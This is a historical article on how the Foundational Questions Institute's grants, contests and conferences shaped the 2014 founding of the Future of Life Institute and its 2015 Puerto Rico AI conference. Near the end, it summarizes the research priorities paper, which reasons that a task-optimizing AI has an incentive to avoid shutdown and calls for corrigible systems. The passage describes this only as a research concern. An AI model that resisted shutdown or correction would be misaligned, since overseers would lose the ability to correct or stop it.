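# The Foundational Questions Institute and the Founding of the Future of Life Institute

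## What FQXi was before 2014

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) is a private, nonprofit funder of research on the foundations of physics and cosmology. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre started FQXi in 2005 and, with three others, FLI in 2014. Within fifteen months, FLI had held a major conference on AI and run the first peer-reviewed grant competition for AI safety research. That was fast for a new charity, but Tegmark and Aguirre had by then spent eight years running grant rounds and essay contests for physicists, which raises the question of how much of FLI's early speed came from FQXi.

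### Launch and purpose

Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, launched FQXi in October 2005 at a Berkeley symposium that the John Templeton Foundation held for the physicist Charles Townes's ninetieth birthday. The foundation, a large American charity that promotes reconciliation between science and religion, supplied the seed money. *Foundational Questions Institute* (Schwarzschild 2005) reported that about $6 million would go out in grants over the first four years. Inside Higher Ed's *Separation of Church and Science* put the founding gift at $6.2 million.

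Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, led the project with Tegmark. Aguirre wrote in *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)* (2006), a guest post for the physics blog Cosmic Variance, that FQXi became a legal entity only in February 2006, the month of its first call for proposals. This is why sources give two different founding dates. The "x" originally stood for "physics and cosmology", and the institute now writes its name FQxI.

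The phrase "Foundational Questions" is older than the institute. In *purity of essence* (April 2005), the physicist Sean Carroll, who later wrote for Cosmic Variance, described being invited to speak at the same Berkeley meeting. The Metanexus Institute was arranging the meeting with Templeton money, as part of a programme named Foundational Questions. It is unclear whether FQXi grew out of that programme or only shared its name.

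Aguirre began his case for the new funder by noting that government agencies tend to support research that uses proven methods and will probably advance science along known routes. He did not object to this, but thought it left some very interesting questions without money. FQXi would therefore look for work that was both "foundational", meaning that its results could change how people understand reality at the deepest level, and "unconventional", meaning rigorous but so speculative or risky that nobody else would pay for it. FQXi's *FAQs* count research on the nature of time as foundational, but not research on making timers smaller.

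Some physicists objected that if such research were worth doing, the ordinary agencies would already fund it. Aguirre answered that Einstein, Bohr, Schrödinger and Pauli would have disagreed. His answer is more an appeal to authority than an argument, but the objection does have a real weakness, because it assumes that agencies are good at judging long shots.

### How a grant round worked

FQXi's procedure is easiest to follow in the "Physics of Information" round, which it advertised in late 2012 and began paying out in September 2013. The grants website Mladiinfo reposted the terms in detail, and FQXi placed a shorter notice in the American Physical Society's newsletter for quantum information researchers, *The Quantum Times* (2012). FQXi offered $3 million in total, in grants of $50,000 to $200,000 lasting one or two years.

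The round opened with a public request for proposals, which set out the theme, sample questions and criteria. The questions included whether information can exist without matter, whether there are limits to how nature processes information, and what information can reveal about black holes. Researchers and outreach specialists at universities and other nonprofit institutions in any country could apply.

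Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information* required applicants to submit an initial proposal by 16 January 2013. This included a curriculum vitae, a draft budget of at most 200 words and a project summary of 300 to 500 words explaining why the project was topical, foundational and unconventional. FQXi assembled a panel to screen the initial proposals and, around 1 March, invited applicants with promising ones to write a full proposal, sometimes with advice on improving it.

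The full proposal, due on 30 April, required much more detail. It could include up to fifteen pages of research description, and it needed a scientific abstract, a summary for laypeople, a detailed budget, a list of the team's other funding and the names of three possible referees. Previous FQXi grantees also had to account for what they had done with their grants. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, much as they would for a government science agency. FQXi warned applicants that an encouraging response at the first stage did not guarantee funding at the second.

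The two-stage design meant that most applicants didn't have to write a fifteen-page proposal and referees had fewer to read. It was also fairly fast, with grants due to start on 1 September, seven and a half months after the first deadline.

FQXi rated proposals by relevance and by "expected scientific impact per dollar". Relevance depended partly on whether the work could be funded elsewhere. FQXi wanted to fill "a gap, not a shortfall", so a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy, and vice versa. To judge impact, reviewers multiplied the likelihood of success by its importance, so a project with a one-in-ten chance could rank level with a near-certain one if its result would matter about ten times as much. Reviewers also considered feasibility, the team's qualifications and the effect of a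 grant on a scientist's career, and FQXi encouraged tight budgets.

As Aguirre described them in 2006, FQXi's bylaws gave scientific decisions to a "Scientific Directorate" made up of the founders, Tegmark and himself, who acted on the advice of the review panels and a Scientific Advisory Panel. Both men therefore had direct experience of choosing among proposals.

FQXi made the payments for this round through its donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. A donor-advised fund is an account from which the charity makes grants on the advice of the donor or a body the donor names. According to the John Templeton Foundation's record of the grant behind the 2013 round, FQXi was responsible for the call, outreach, review and selection, while the fund handled due diligence on the recipients, disbursement and financial reporting. This is why FQXi wrote in the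 call that it had "recommended", rather than awarded, over $7.6 million in grants since 2006. Because the fund handled the paperwork, FQXi could run an international programme with a small staff, and it has never had a physical office.

### The four rounds to 2013

FQXi completed four rounds of large grants before FLI existed. The totals below are sums of the individual awards in its *Zenith Grants*, as the large grants are now called.

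| Year | Theme | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Foundational Questions in Physics and Cosmology | 30 | $2.18 million |
| 2008 | Foundational Questions in Physics and Cosmology | 33 | $2.68 million |
| 2010 | The Nature of Time | 23 | $1.98 million |
| 2013 | Physics of Information | 37 | $3.00 million |

That makes 123 grants and about $9.8 million, or roughly $80,000 a grant. Competition was stiff from the start. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reported in his blog post *The Templeton Foundation* that FQXi had received 172 proposals requesting $23 million and had $2 million to offer. The awards, made after his post, totaled slightly more than $2 million. In 2013 FQXi received 211 initial applications for 37 grants, according to the Institute for Quantum Computing's *IQC researchers awarded FQXi grant* (2013). In both years a little more than one applicant in six succeeded.

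The first grantees included Brian Greene, for work on arrows of time, and Paul Kwiat, for a laboratory test of Bell's inequalities, which bear on whether quantum mechanics is compatible with local hidden causes. Abraham Loeb received $47,370 to look for intelligent extraterrestrial life with a radio telescope array. Some money went to public outreach, including two grants to the Boston broadcaster WGBH. The projects were perhaps less unusual than FQXi's stated purpose would suggest. Writing in *Foundational Questioners Announced* in July 2006, Carroll thought that almost all of the first projects could have found government money, though with more difficulty. None of the 123 project titles mentions artificial intelligence, so FLI did not inherit a body of AI research from these rounds.

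### Members, contests and other donors

FQXi also recruited physicists as members. Under the current rules in FQXi's *Membership*, the lead researcher on a large grant may nominate two new members, the first-prize winner of an essay contest may nominate one, and existing members put forward names every year. FQXi then invites a small number of the nominees. Members can attend its conferences, which few other people are invited to, and can apply for small grants. These grants were planned from the beginning. In 2005 Tegmark promised "low-hassle minigrants" for travel and workshops, and they now run to $15,000 each. It is less certain how closely the nomination rules before 2014 matched the present ones. If they were similar, each grant round would have enlarged the network as well as paid for research, but it would also have favoured people whom the members already knew. FQXi has since acknowledged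 that problem and opened nominations to the public for a time.

FQXi had well-known advisers from the start. *FQX* (2005), a blog post from October of that year, lists the physicists Lee Smolin and Frank Wilczek and the astronomer Martin Rees, who later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. *Foundational Questions Institute*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, as a member of the advisory board. The copy is undated, but it mentions four grant rounds, so it must date from 2013 or later. It is weak evidence for when Bostrom joined, but if it is right, FQXi had ties to the two university centres most concerned with human extinction.

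FQXi's essay contests were open to everyone. It held the first in 2008, on the nature of time, and four more by the end of 2013, on what is ultimately possible in physics, whether reality is digital or analog, which assumptions of physics are wrong, and whether information is more basic than matter. In the digital-or-analog contest, first prize was $10,000, and *Scientific American* joined as co-sponsor. The magazine's later *It from Bit or Bit from It?* explains that, under this arrangement, one of its editors sat on the jury and the magazine considered the best entries for publication. Although the contests gave outsiders a way in, four of the five first-prize winners up to 2013 (Julian Barbour, Louis Crane, Robert Spekkens and Matthew Leifer) also appear in FQXi's list of grantees.

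Donors other than Templeton show up most clearly in the contests. In March 2006 the Templeton Foundation was FQXi's only source of money, and Aguirre wrote that Templeton was urging FQXi to find others. The list of past contests in FQxI's *How Quantum is Life?* (2025) names Astrid and Bruce McWilliams as sponsors in 2009, the Peter and Patricia Gruber Foundation in every contest from 2010 to 2023, and SubMeta in 2012. It lists no sponsor for the first contest. Templeton appears beside Gruber in 2013 and 2014, and FQxI's *Competitions* also credits FLI and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn for the 2014 contest.

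Templeton paid for the 2006 round of large grants and, as Woit's *Templeton Funds Physics of Information* also noted, the 2013 round. It probably paid for the 2008 round as well, since the 2006 and 2008 rounds together cost $4.9 million, which would fit within the original four-year gift. FQXi had more funders by 2013, but they mostly supported its cheaper activities.

### The dispute over Templeton's money

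This dependence on one donor bothered some physicists. Carroll thought the attempt to reconcile science and religion was misguided, and had already turned down Templeton money. When he introduced Aguirre's guest post in March 2006, he called FQXi a great idea but added that "some of us have questions" about who was paying for it. Woit worried that scientists who took the money would lend Templeton their prestige, whatever they did with it. He also pointed out that Sir John Templeton was handing control of the foundation to his son, whose politics and religion were more conservative, so its benign record might not continue.

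Tegmark had tried to settle the matter at the launch by telling Schwarzschild that the choice of grantees would be "fully independent of the Templeton Foundation's philosophical and religious interests". Aguirre said that no donor had any control over the selection or renewal of individual grants, and that Templeton's only condition was that FQXi follow its own charter in making grants. He added that if the research reflected well on Templeton, the foundation deserved it for giving a large sum without strings.

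The first awards largely bore this out. Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006) summarised a newspaper report that presented the programme as physics "with potential theological implications". Carroll, however, went through the grantees, found nothing about "finding God by doing theoretical physics", and congratulated Tegmark and Aguirre. He still had what he called an extremely mild worry that good publicity for FQXi would help Templeton's larger cause. A guarantee about who picks the grantees could not address that worry, and Aguirre had not really tried to address it; he thought it fair for Templeton to get the credit.

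The guarantee also did not cover the choice of subject. FQXi's charter described its questions as bearing on theology and religious belief, and Aguirre gave this as the reason for Templeton's interest. If Templeton already liked the questions, it did not need to influence individual awards. That is a common arrangement between a foundation and the people it funds, and neither Carroll nor Woit accused Templeton of interfering with an award. Carroll had stayed out of the first round because of the Templeton connection, but wrote that he might apply one day if FQXi found other donors. In 2015 he received a grant of $60,044.

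## How FLI was founded in 2014

Three of FLI's five founders had attended FQXi conferences together before FLI existed. Tegmark and Aguirre ran the conferences, and Jaan Tallinn was a guest at two of them. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, had begun donating to groups that work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The other two founders, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, had no visible connection with FQXi's programmes.

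### Tallinn at FQXi's conferences

In August 2011 FQXi held a conference on the nature of time aboard a cruise ship off the Norwegian coast. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who was on board, wrote in *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011) that about 130 scientists attended, and mentioned Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn among them. FQXi had combined its conference with a similar event that others were planning, so the guests also included neurobiologists, psychologists and several people interested in artificial intelligence. It is therefore not certain that FQXi itself invited Tallinn.

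It is also unclear whether Tallinn and Tegmark already knew each other. In *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of AI, Tegmark (2017) describes FLI's founding and calls Tallinn "my friend", but does not explain how they met.

They were together again in January 2014, when FQXi held a conference on the physics of information on Vieques, a small island off Puerto Rico. According to FQXi's schedule, the last item before dinner on 9 January was a two-hour panel called "Science and Society", about how "big-picture science thinking" could help society and vice versa. Tegmark was the moderator, and Tallinn was the first of eleven panelists. Aguirre was scheduled to moderate a session on black holes that morning.

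According to the schedule, three future founders were at the same conference in Vieques thirteen days before Aguirre agreed to help start FLI. The schedule doesn't show whether any of them discussed a new organisation there, and Tegmark doesn't mention Vieques in his account of the founding.

### An essay contest about humanity's future

FQXi's sixth essay contest, "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?", opened on the day of the panel. The full rules, which a blog reposted as *Foundational Questions Institute's Essay Contest* (2014), set the opening for 4 p.m. Eastern time, or 5 p.m. in Puerto Rico, when the panel was due to start. FQXi probably meant the two to coincide, since Tallinn was one of the contest's sponsors.

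The five earlier contests had all been about physics. For this one, FQXi asked entrants to describe the best state that humanity could realistically achieve, a plan for getting there, and who would carry out the plan. They also had to explain which technologies the plan relied on and how to reduce their risks. FQXi wanted optimistic entries because it thought that prophecies of "gloom and doom" might be self-fulfilling. It still told entrants to touch on physics, cosmology or a related field.

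Tallinn sponsored the contest alongside two of FQXi's established donors, the Gruber Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation, and *Scientific American* was the media partner. The rules do not list what each sponsor paid for. The prizes totaled $40,000: a first prize of $10,000, two prizes of $5,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000. The judges could add up to two $1,000 awards for entrants who were not professionals or academics. FQXi would invite any of the top eight who were not already members to join.

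Entries closed on 18 April. FQXi members and fellow entrants rated the essays until the end of May to choose forty finalists, which a confidential panel of experts then ranked. The judges gave one-third of the weight to relevance and two-thirds to interest, which covered originality, rigour and clear writing. People who worked on existential risk also heard about the contest. On 10 February, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, posted the question to a futurist mailing list and asked readers to spread the word (Sandberg 2014, *Essay contest*).

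The contest's wording is close to that of FLI's first mission statement. FQXi asked how humanity should "attempt to steer its own course" in light of "fundamentally new technologies". Four and a half months later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced FLI's launch in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The mission quoted there included finding "positive ways for humanity to steer its own course" in view of new technologies and challenges, and "developing optimistic visions of the future". The contest had also asked for optimistic visions rather than dystopian ones.

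The two texts share an optimism and an emphasis on new technology as well as a phrase, which makes coincidence less likely. The simplest explanation is that the same people worked on both. FQXi must have chosen the theme and secured the sponsors before 9 January, which suggests that some of the thinking behind FLI's mission began inside FQXi, probably in 2013.

FLI later took some of the credit for the contest. Its *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014) described it as one that "we ran in partnership with" FQxI. FLI cannot have been a partner from the start, because the contest opened two weeks before Aguirre agreed to join, and the rules name Tallinn as a sponsor but do not mention FLI. FLI may have joined later, since the judging ran into the summer, or Jesse Galef, who wrote the newsletter, may have counted Tallinn's sponsorship as FLI's. FQxI's list of competitions credits both Tallinn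 and FLI, which fits either explanation.

### What each founder brought

Tegmark's epilogue to *Life 3.0* is the fullest account of the founding. He took part in the events and wrote about them affectionately roughly three years later, but he gives enough dates to put them in order.

Tegmark learned about the nuclear arms race at fourteen and had worried ever since that technology was becoming powerful faster than people were becoming wise. He included a chapter on the problem in his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, which was otherwise mostly about physics. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about problems unless he had thought seriously about what he could do. On his book tour that January, he and his wife, Chita-Tegmark, began to plan a nonprofit.

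Tegmark was already interested in humanity's survival before FLI was founded. The Kurzweil Library's *Max Tegmark* (2013) presents his June 2013 talk "the future of life, a cosmic perspective", credited to FHI, about what people must do to survive in the short and long term. In an undated essay, Edge's *Life As We Know It*, he warned against complacency about losing life on Earth, and his byline identified him as FQXi's scientific director. He mentioned FQXi when introducing himself to readers in both places, although its grants had nothing to do with the subject.

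According to Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark insisted that the new organisation have a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". The name Future of Humanity Institute was taken, so the couple settled on Future of Life Institute, which they also thought more inclusive. In *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a profile on FLI's website, she credits her husband with getting her enthusiastic about both intelligence and activism. She was the only founder with a background in the social sciences, and she recalls that it took her some time to see this as an important perspective.

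On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, where the couple had dinner with Aguirre and persuaded him to join. Tegmark describes him as an old friend who had put up with running FQXi with him for over a decade. FLI benefited from that experience, because the two men had already built a nonprofit, raised money and chosen grantees together, and knew how each other worked.

Aguirre's account has less of a founding moment than Tegmark's. On the podcast AXRP (2025), he recalled that he, Tegmark and "a few others" had begun to think about transformative technologies and how to steer them in a better direction. AI was "just starting to work a little bit", and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, seemed decades away or more. He found the subject "pleasantly abstract". His account is a reminder that the founders were not responding to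 an emergency in 2014.

The following week, Tegmark visited DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million. He came away with a "visceral feeling" that it might really succeed in its aim of solving intelligence. The next evening he spoke to Tallinn on Skype, and after an hour Tallinn agreed to give FLI up to $100,000 a year. Another donor, Matt Wage, gave a smaller amount of seed money.

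Tallinn made this commitment in only an hour, and Tegmark wrote that Tallinn had trusted him more than he had earned. But the two already knew each other. Tallinn had sat on Tegmark's panel in Vieques about three weeks earlier, and he was already funding a contest that Tegmark and Aguirre's institute was running. It is reasonable to think that these ties made the decision easier, although Tegmark does not make the connection.

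Krakovna was the last to join. Tegmark thought FLI needed somebody to lead a team of young volunteers, and he considered Krakovna "the logical choice". She was a Harvard graduate student who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She had set up a house called the Citadel, where about a dozen young people hoped to bring more reason into their own lives and the world. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark invited her over for sushi in early February, and by his account FLI was founded before they finished eating.

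In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, Krakovna credits the rationality community, rather than physics, with leading her to co-found FLI. During graduate school she joined this loose network of people who try to improve their own reasoning, many of whom took the dangers of advanced AI seriously early on. It convinced her that the long-term future and AI safety were important.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, the five founders still make up its board in 2026, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

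### The founding date and the launch

Some reference works date FLI's founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May. The dates can differ because the founding took about four months. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had the idea in January, the group was complete in early February, and FLI launched publicly on 24 May. A photograph in *Life 3.0* shows the five founders on 23 May celebrating FLI's incorporation.

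Tegmark does not link March to a specific event. The photograph shows the date of the celebration, but not necessarily of the legal filing, so the founders may have registered the organisation, or begun to treat it as existing, in March. May is the safer date because FLI itself uses it and the launch is publicly documented.

The launch took place on a Saturday evening in a large MIT auditorium, which Tegmark remembers as packed. The title was "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", and the moderator was Alan Alda, the actor and science presenter. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed each speaker's subject:

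| Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|
| George Church, geneticist | Synthetic biology |
| Ting Wu, geneticist | Personal genetics |
| Andrew McAfee, researcher on technology and the economy | Economic abundance and inequality in the "second machine age" |
| Frank Wilczek, physicist | Near-term AI and autonomous weapons |
| Jaan Tallinn | Long-term AI and the "singularity" |

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows. Two of the five subjects at FLI's launch panel were about AI, and another two were about biotechnology. FLI's focus was therefore broader at its launch than its later reputation suggests, and the programme had little in common with an FQXi conference. Wilczek was the only physicist on the panel, and he came to talk about AI.

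### The two advisory boards

FQXi's influence may also show in FLI's advisory board. The best list of FQXi's council is in the undated copy of a Wikipedia article that also named Nick Bostrom. Three of the ten people listed (David Chalmers, Alan Guth and Martin Rees) are still on the council in FQXi's *Our Team*, which gives the older list some support.

Future of Humanity Institute staff, announcing FLI's launch, called Church, Alda and Wilczek board members. In January 2015, The Register's *Hawking and friends* listed Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Morgan Freeman as members of the scientific advisory board, and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* added Rees and Bostrom. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was another early member. Musk joined only after Tegmark contacted him in August 2014.

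| Named as adviser to | People |
|---|---|
| Both institutes | Nick Bostrom, Martin Rees, Frank Wilczek |
| FQXi | John Barrow, Gregory Chaitin, David Chalmers, Alan Guth, Eva Silverstein, Lee Smolin, Dieter Zeh |
| FLI | Alan Alda, George Church, Morgan Freeman, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell |

At least three of FQXi's ten advisers also advised FLI. The number could be higher, because none of the notices lists FLI's whole board.

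The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tegmark had another way of reaching each of the three. Wilczek was a colleague in the MIT physics department. Rees had co-founded CSER, which Tegmark advised. Bostrom ran FHI, which had featured Tegmark's talk in 2013. FQXi had probably helped Tegmark get to know such people well, since Wilczek and Rees had advised it since its first months in 2005, but there is no evidence that he approached them as FQXi advisers.

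Tegmark was building FLI's board for a different audience from FQXi's. Most of the FQXi advisers who did not join FLI's board were physicists, mathematicians or philosophers whom FQXi's applicants would respect. FLI added a geneticist, a leading AI researcher, an entrepreneur and two actors. The actors, Alda and Freeman, were both experienced at presenting science to the public, and Tegmark already knew them.

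### Influences from outside FQXi

Tallinn had been involved with existential risk before he funded FLI. He had founded CSER with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. SCAI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, also mentions his support for other organisations in the field and his former role as an investor director of DeepMind. When CSER reported the launch of FLI, it introduced him first as a founder of CSER.

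Tallinn and Tegmark were also connected through CSER. On 6 May 2014 the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) publicised an article in which Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek called for more research on the risks of AI. The faculty identified the first three as members of CSER's advisory board. Tegmark counts this article as FLI's first project, but FLI had not yet launched, and Hawking, Russell and Tegmark could just as well have come together through CSER. So even without FQXi, Tegmark would have had a connection to Tallinn and to some of the best-known members of FLI's board. It is less clear whether Tallinn would have backed him as readily.

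Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic, did a great deal to make AI risk a public subject. But it cannot have prompted FLI's founding, because it came out in Britain only in July 2014 (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom's earlier work may well have done so. He had created FHI to study questions of this kind, Tegmark had already appeared under its banner, and FLI's founders chose their name partly because FHI already had the most similar one.

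During the book tour, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that does technical research on AI safety, and Tegmark asked how he could help. The founders came to regard FHI, CSER and MIRI as sister organisations. They planned to concentrate on outreach, for which they had academic contacts in Boston and volunteers, rather than duplicate those groups' research.

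Those volunteers came more from Krakovna and the local rationality community than from FQXi. Tegmark describes regular brainstorming meetings at his house, where dozens of students, professors and other local thinkers rated one another's ideas and turned the best into projects. FQXi had no equivalent, and its conferences were mostly for members, while FLI invited anyone interested near Boston to get in touch. The Register still described FLI as volunteer-run in January 2015.

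## The Puerto Rico AI conference of January 2015

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, a little over seven months after its launch at MIT. According to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), the aim was to bring people who build AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to find research that could increase AI's benefits while avoiding pitfalls. Tegmark and Aguirre had run FQXi's Vieques conference almost exactly a year earlier, with a similar timetable but hardly any of the same guests.

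### Organisers and funding

An eleven-member scientific committee organised the conference, and Tegmark was its only physicist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the other members, including DeepMind's founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell were also members, and had co-chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008–09.

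A separate group of seven local organisers included every FLI founder except Tallinn. The other three were Susan Young; János Kramár, who had joined FLI as a researcher and event organiser; and Richard Mallah, an AI researcher at a software company.

FLI credited Tallinn, CSER and itself jointly with "funding and organizational support". CSER (2015) wrote more specifically that FLI organised the conference with CSER's help and Tallinn paid for it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, 2015) also claimed a role. In December 2015 it posted an entry reading "Organizer / technical agenda author", in collaboration with FLI. The entry doesn't name anyone, but it links to the conference's research agenda, which FHI's Daniel Dewey co-wrote, so it probably refers to him.

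### Programme and rules

The conference had four themes: economics; law and ethics; the creation of human-level AI; and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI improves itself so rapidly that it far surpasses people. Each theme had a review talk on the first morning and later a three-hour session, typically a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel discussion.

On Saturday afternoon, Andrew McAfee and two other speakers discussed how to benefit economically from AI without harming workers. On Sunday morning, Hassabis and others discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers asked them to leave the consequences until the afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who had long warned about advanced AI, were on the panel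 that followed. Monday morning covered law and ethics, including who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Google's general counsel was one of the panelists.

After lunch on both full days, guests had two and a quarter hours for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". The groups then had fifteen minutes to report back.

FLI kept journalists out and did not announce the conference until it was over. It also applied what it called "Chatham House Rules", under which it would not share anyone's talks or statements without their permission. The usual Chatham House Rule is looser, since it lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. Most speakers later agreed to post their talks. The panel discussions and beach sessions, where participants would probably have voiced any serious disagreements, remain private.

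### The open letter and the research priorities

The conference produced an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). One participant from the Future of Humanity Institute noted on the institute's website that the letter circulated at the conference, so the organisers may have drafted some of it beforehand.

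The letter is four paragraphs long. The signatories observed that AI was improving steadily and becoming commercially valuable, which would attract more investment. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and summed up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

This mild wording made the letter easy to sign. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers who are not on the conference's attendee list. The number of signatures is good evidence that AI researchers accepted safety as a proper research subject, but not that they shared Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's fears.

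The longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave examples of the research the letter called for. Kramár and Mallah contributed heavily to the first version, and conference guests also gave their views.

The short-term priorities began with economics, law and ethics. The authors asked which jobs machines would take over and when, who should be liable for accidents involving self-driving cars, and whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. They then divided the technical work into four problems:

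| Problem | What researchers need to find out |
|---|---|
| Verification | Whether a system meets its formal specification |
| Validity | Whether a system that meets its specification still behaves in unwanted ways |
| Security | How to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system |
| Control | How people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running |

The difference between verification and validity matters most for the argument. A proof that an AI system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If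 the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely, so its designers should have asked for a clean floor instead.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" used the same four headings for long-term research on machines that might outperform people at most mental tasks. Validity included the problem of giving a machine human values that nobody can write down in full. One possible approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by observing what they do. Control included the problem of switching a system off. A machine that picks the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would stop it from finishing. The paper therefore called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction.

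They acknowledged that researchers disagreed widely about whether such machines would arrive in the foreseeable future. But they argued that the probability only had to be non-negligible to justify the modest spending they proposed, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. This argument is reasonable, although it gives no guidance on how much to spend.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes itself as a natural continuation of the AAAI panel and other efforts within AI. It does not mention FQXi and owes little to physics.

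### How people judged the conference

The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then linked to the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the most detailed outside assessments of the conference. One of its staff, Howie Lempel, attended. The project praised FLI in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) for organising the conference quickly, attracting an impressive group and achieving "a decisive result". By then Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for AI safety research.

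Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*, from March 2016, went further, stating that the conference had attracted prominent people who had not previously shown an interest in AI safety, and that many of them seemed to take the issue more seriously afterwards. This was an impression rather than a measurement. Open Philanthropy was also explaining its own grants to FLI in both accounts, and FLI's staff reviewed them before publication. But Open Philanthropy also criticised FLI's communication and planning during the later grant competition.

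Aguirre remembers the conference mainly for the people it brought together. He told AXRP in 2025 that FLI had got academics, companies, nonprofits and a few policymakers talking to each other when none of them yet were. He said the heads of rival AI laboratories could then be in one room "smiling and agreeing with each other", which he no longer thought possible.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*, the conference and the open letter inspired a group of economists and business leaders to publish their own letter on AI and the economy, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the organising committee. FLI held a similar conference two years later, as UC Santa Cruz Magazine (2019) noted in a profile of Aguirre, and used it to develop 23 principles for AI.

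### The resemblance to FQXi's conferences

The Vieques meeting was FQXi's fourth international conference. FQXi told prospective guests that it was invitation-only and would be held on a "secluded island", at a hotel with private beaches. It also said the location and schedule would "maximize interaction". FQXi's *Questions* lists eight fields that the institute meant to draw people from, including philosophy, computer science and neuroscience.

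The two conferences were most alike in their timetables. According to FQXi's *Schedule*, the first full day at Vieques had a session from nine to noon, an hour for lunch, breakout groups from one o'clock, a short break, reports from the groups and then another long session. The first two full days in San Juan followed the same order, with the same hours until one o'clock. At both conferences, a session usually opened with a few speakers, followed by a larger panel.

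The opening morning in San Juan also had an FQXi precedent. According to FQXi's *Schedule*, Tegmark and Aguirre began an earlier conference at the Saga Hotel with half-hour overview talks, one for each field.

| | Vieques, 2014 | San Juan, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5 to 10 January | 2 to 5 January |
| Subject | Physics of information | AI and its effects |
| Setting | Beach hotel on a small island | By the beach in Puerto Rico's capital |
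| Breakout groups | One afternoon | Two afternoons |
| Leisure | Group hike, boat tours, free time | Free time alongside the breakout groups |
| Journalists | Attended and took part | Not admitted |
| Public record | Recordings of talks and panels | Talks that speakers chose to post |

FQXi treated the press very differently. The journalists George Musser and Valerie Jamieson each moderated a session at Vieques and sat on a panel. In Scientific American's *Physics Week in Review* (2014), a blogger for the magazine described live-tweeting many of the talks with Musser, while FQXi gradually put the audio online. The magazine also covered an FQXi conference in print, in Scientific American's *What Is Information, Anyway?*

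FLI said it kept the press out so that participants could speak candidly. That makes sense, because an executive at Google or DeepMind who speculated about dangerous AI might have ended up in a headline, whereas a physicist could argue about black holes in public with little risk. FLI did want publicity for the results, however. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists more than a dozen outlets that had covered the open letter, including the BBC and the *Financial Times*.

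The conferences also had different purposes. FQXi wanted physicists to talk to each other and did not ask them to agree on anything. FLI wanted a list of research directions that leading AI researchers would publicly support, and it had one within a week of the conference's end.

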